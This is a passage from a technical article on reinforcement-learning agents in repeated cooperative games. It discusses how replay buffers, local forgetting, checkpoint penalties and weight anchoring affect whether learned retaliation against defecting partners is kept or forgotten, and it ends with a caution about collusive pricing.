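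These agents shared one reward and had no reason to exploit each other. In a repeated game, both remedies help the agent respond correctly to its current partner, so they could also teach it to forgive. A fingerprint might preserve retaliation for data marked "early", but if the partner started defecting again late in training, the agent would still use the response it had learned for late data. The partner's defection rate over recent rounds would probably be a better input.

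*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a buffer that discards old data only where newer data can replace them. When a new transition arrives and its neighbourhood is full, the buffer removes the oldest transition from that neighbourhood. A repeated-game version could keep a separate queue for each situation and action.

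They tested the local-forgetting buffer on single agents that learn a model of their environment. The agents could reach one goal worth 4 or another worth 2. The first goal's value then fell to 1, and the agents trained only near that goal. In a task where agents drive a cart up a hill, those with an ordinary buffer failed to adapt even when the buffer held all 4.5 million samples. Those with the local-forgetting buffer came close to the best possible performance with about 30,000. These results are averages over ten runs.

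Cooperation creates a harder problem, because the partner's response to defection can change while the agent sees hardly any defections, so almost no new data arrive to replace the outdated transitions. The buffer's distance measure could also fail, because it learns to treat situations one step apart as close. "My partner cooperated" and "my partner defected" are often one step apart, so the buffer might delete punishment transitions as it adds cooperative rounds. Labelling the situations by hand avoids this.

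### Choose what to preserve

A protected store of punishment episodes is a good first choice for an off-policy learner if cooperative updates are erasing retaliation that current rewards still favour. An on-policy learner can use restarts instead. If the partner has changed, a developer should collect some fresh punishment episodes before relying on the store.

If forgiveness earns more reward than retaliation but the agent must still deter future defectors, a checkpoint penalty is more suitable because it doesn't depend on the current reward for retaliation. It also targets behaviour more directly than weight anchoring, so anchoring is mainly useful when the developer can't keep or recreate the punishment states. Whichever method the developer uses, the forced-deviation test should include partners and histories absent from the protected data.

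The checkpoint with the lowest q is often a bad target. Suppose each player accidentally defects 1% of the time after its partner cooperates. Two players with q = 0.02 will then defect in a third of all rounds, while two with q = 0.3 will defect in about 3%. With b = 2 and c = 1, players with q = 0.3 still deter defection (r = 0.69) unless future rounds count for much less than the current one, so a developer could set the penalty's target to 0.3 instead of copying a harsher checkpoint.

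When agents set prices, the retaliation that deters undercutting can keep prices high at customers' expense. A developer who finds such a response should not preserve it, and may want to train the agent to stop punishing price cuts.
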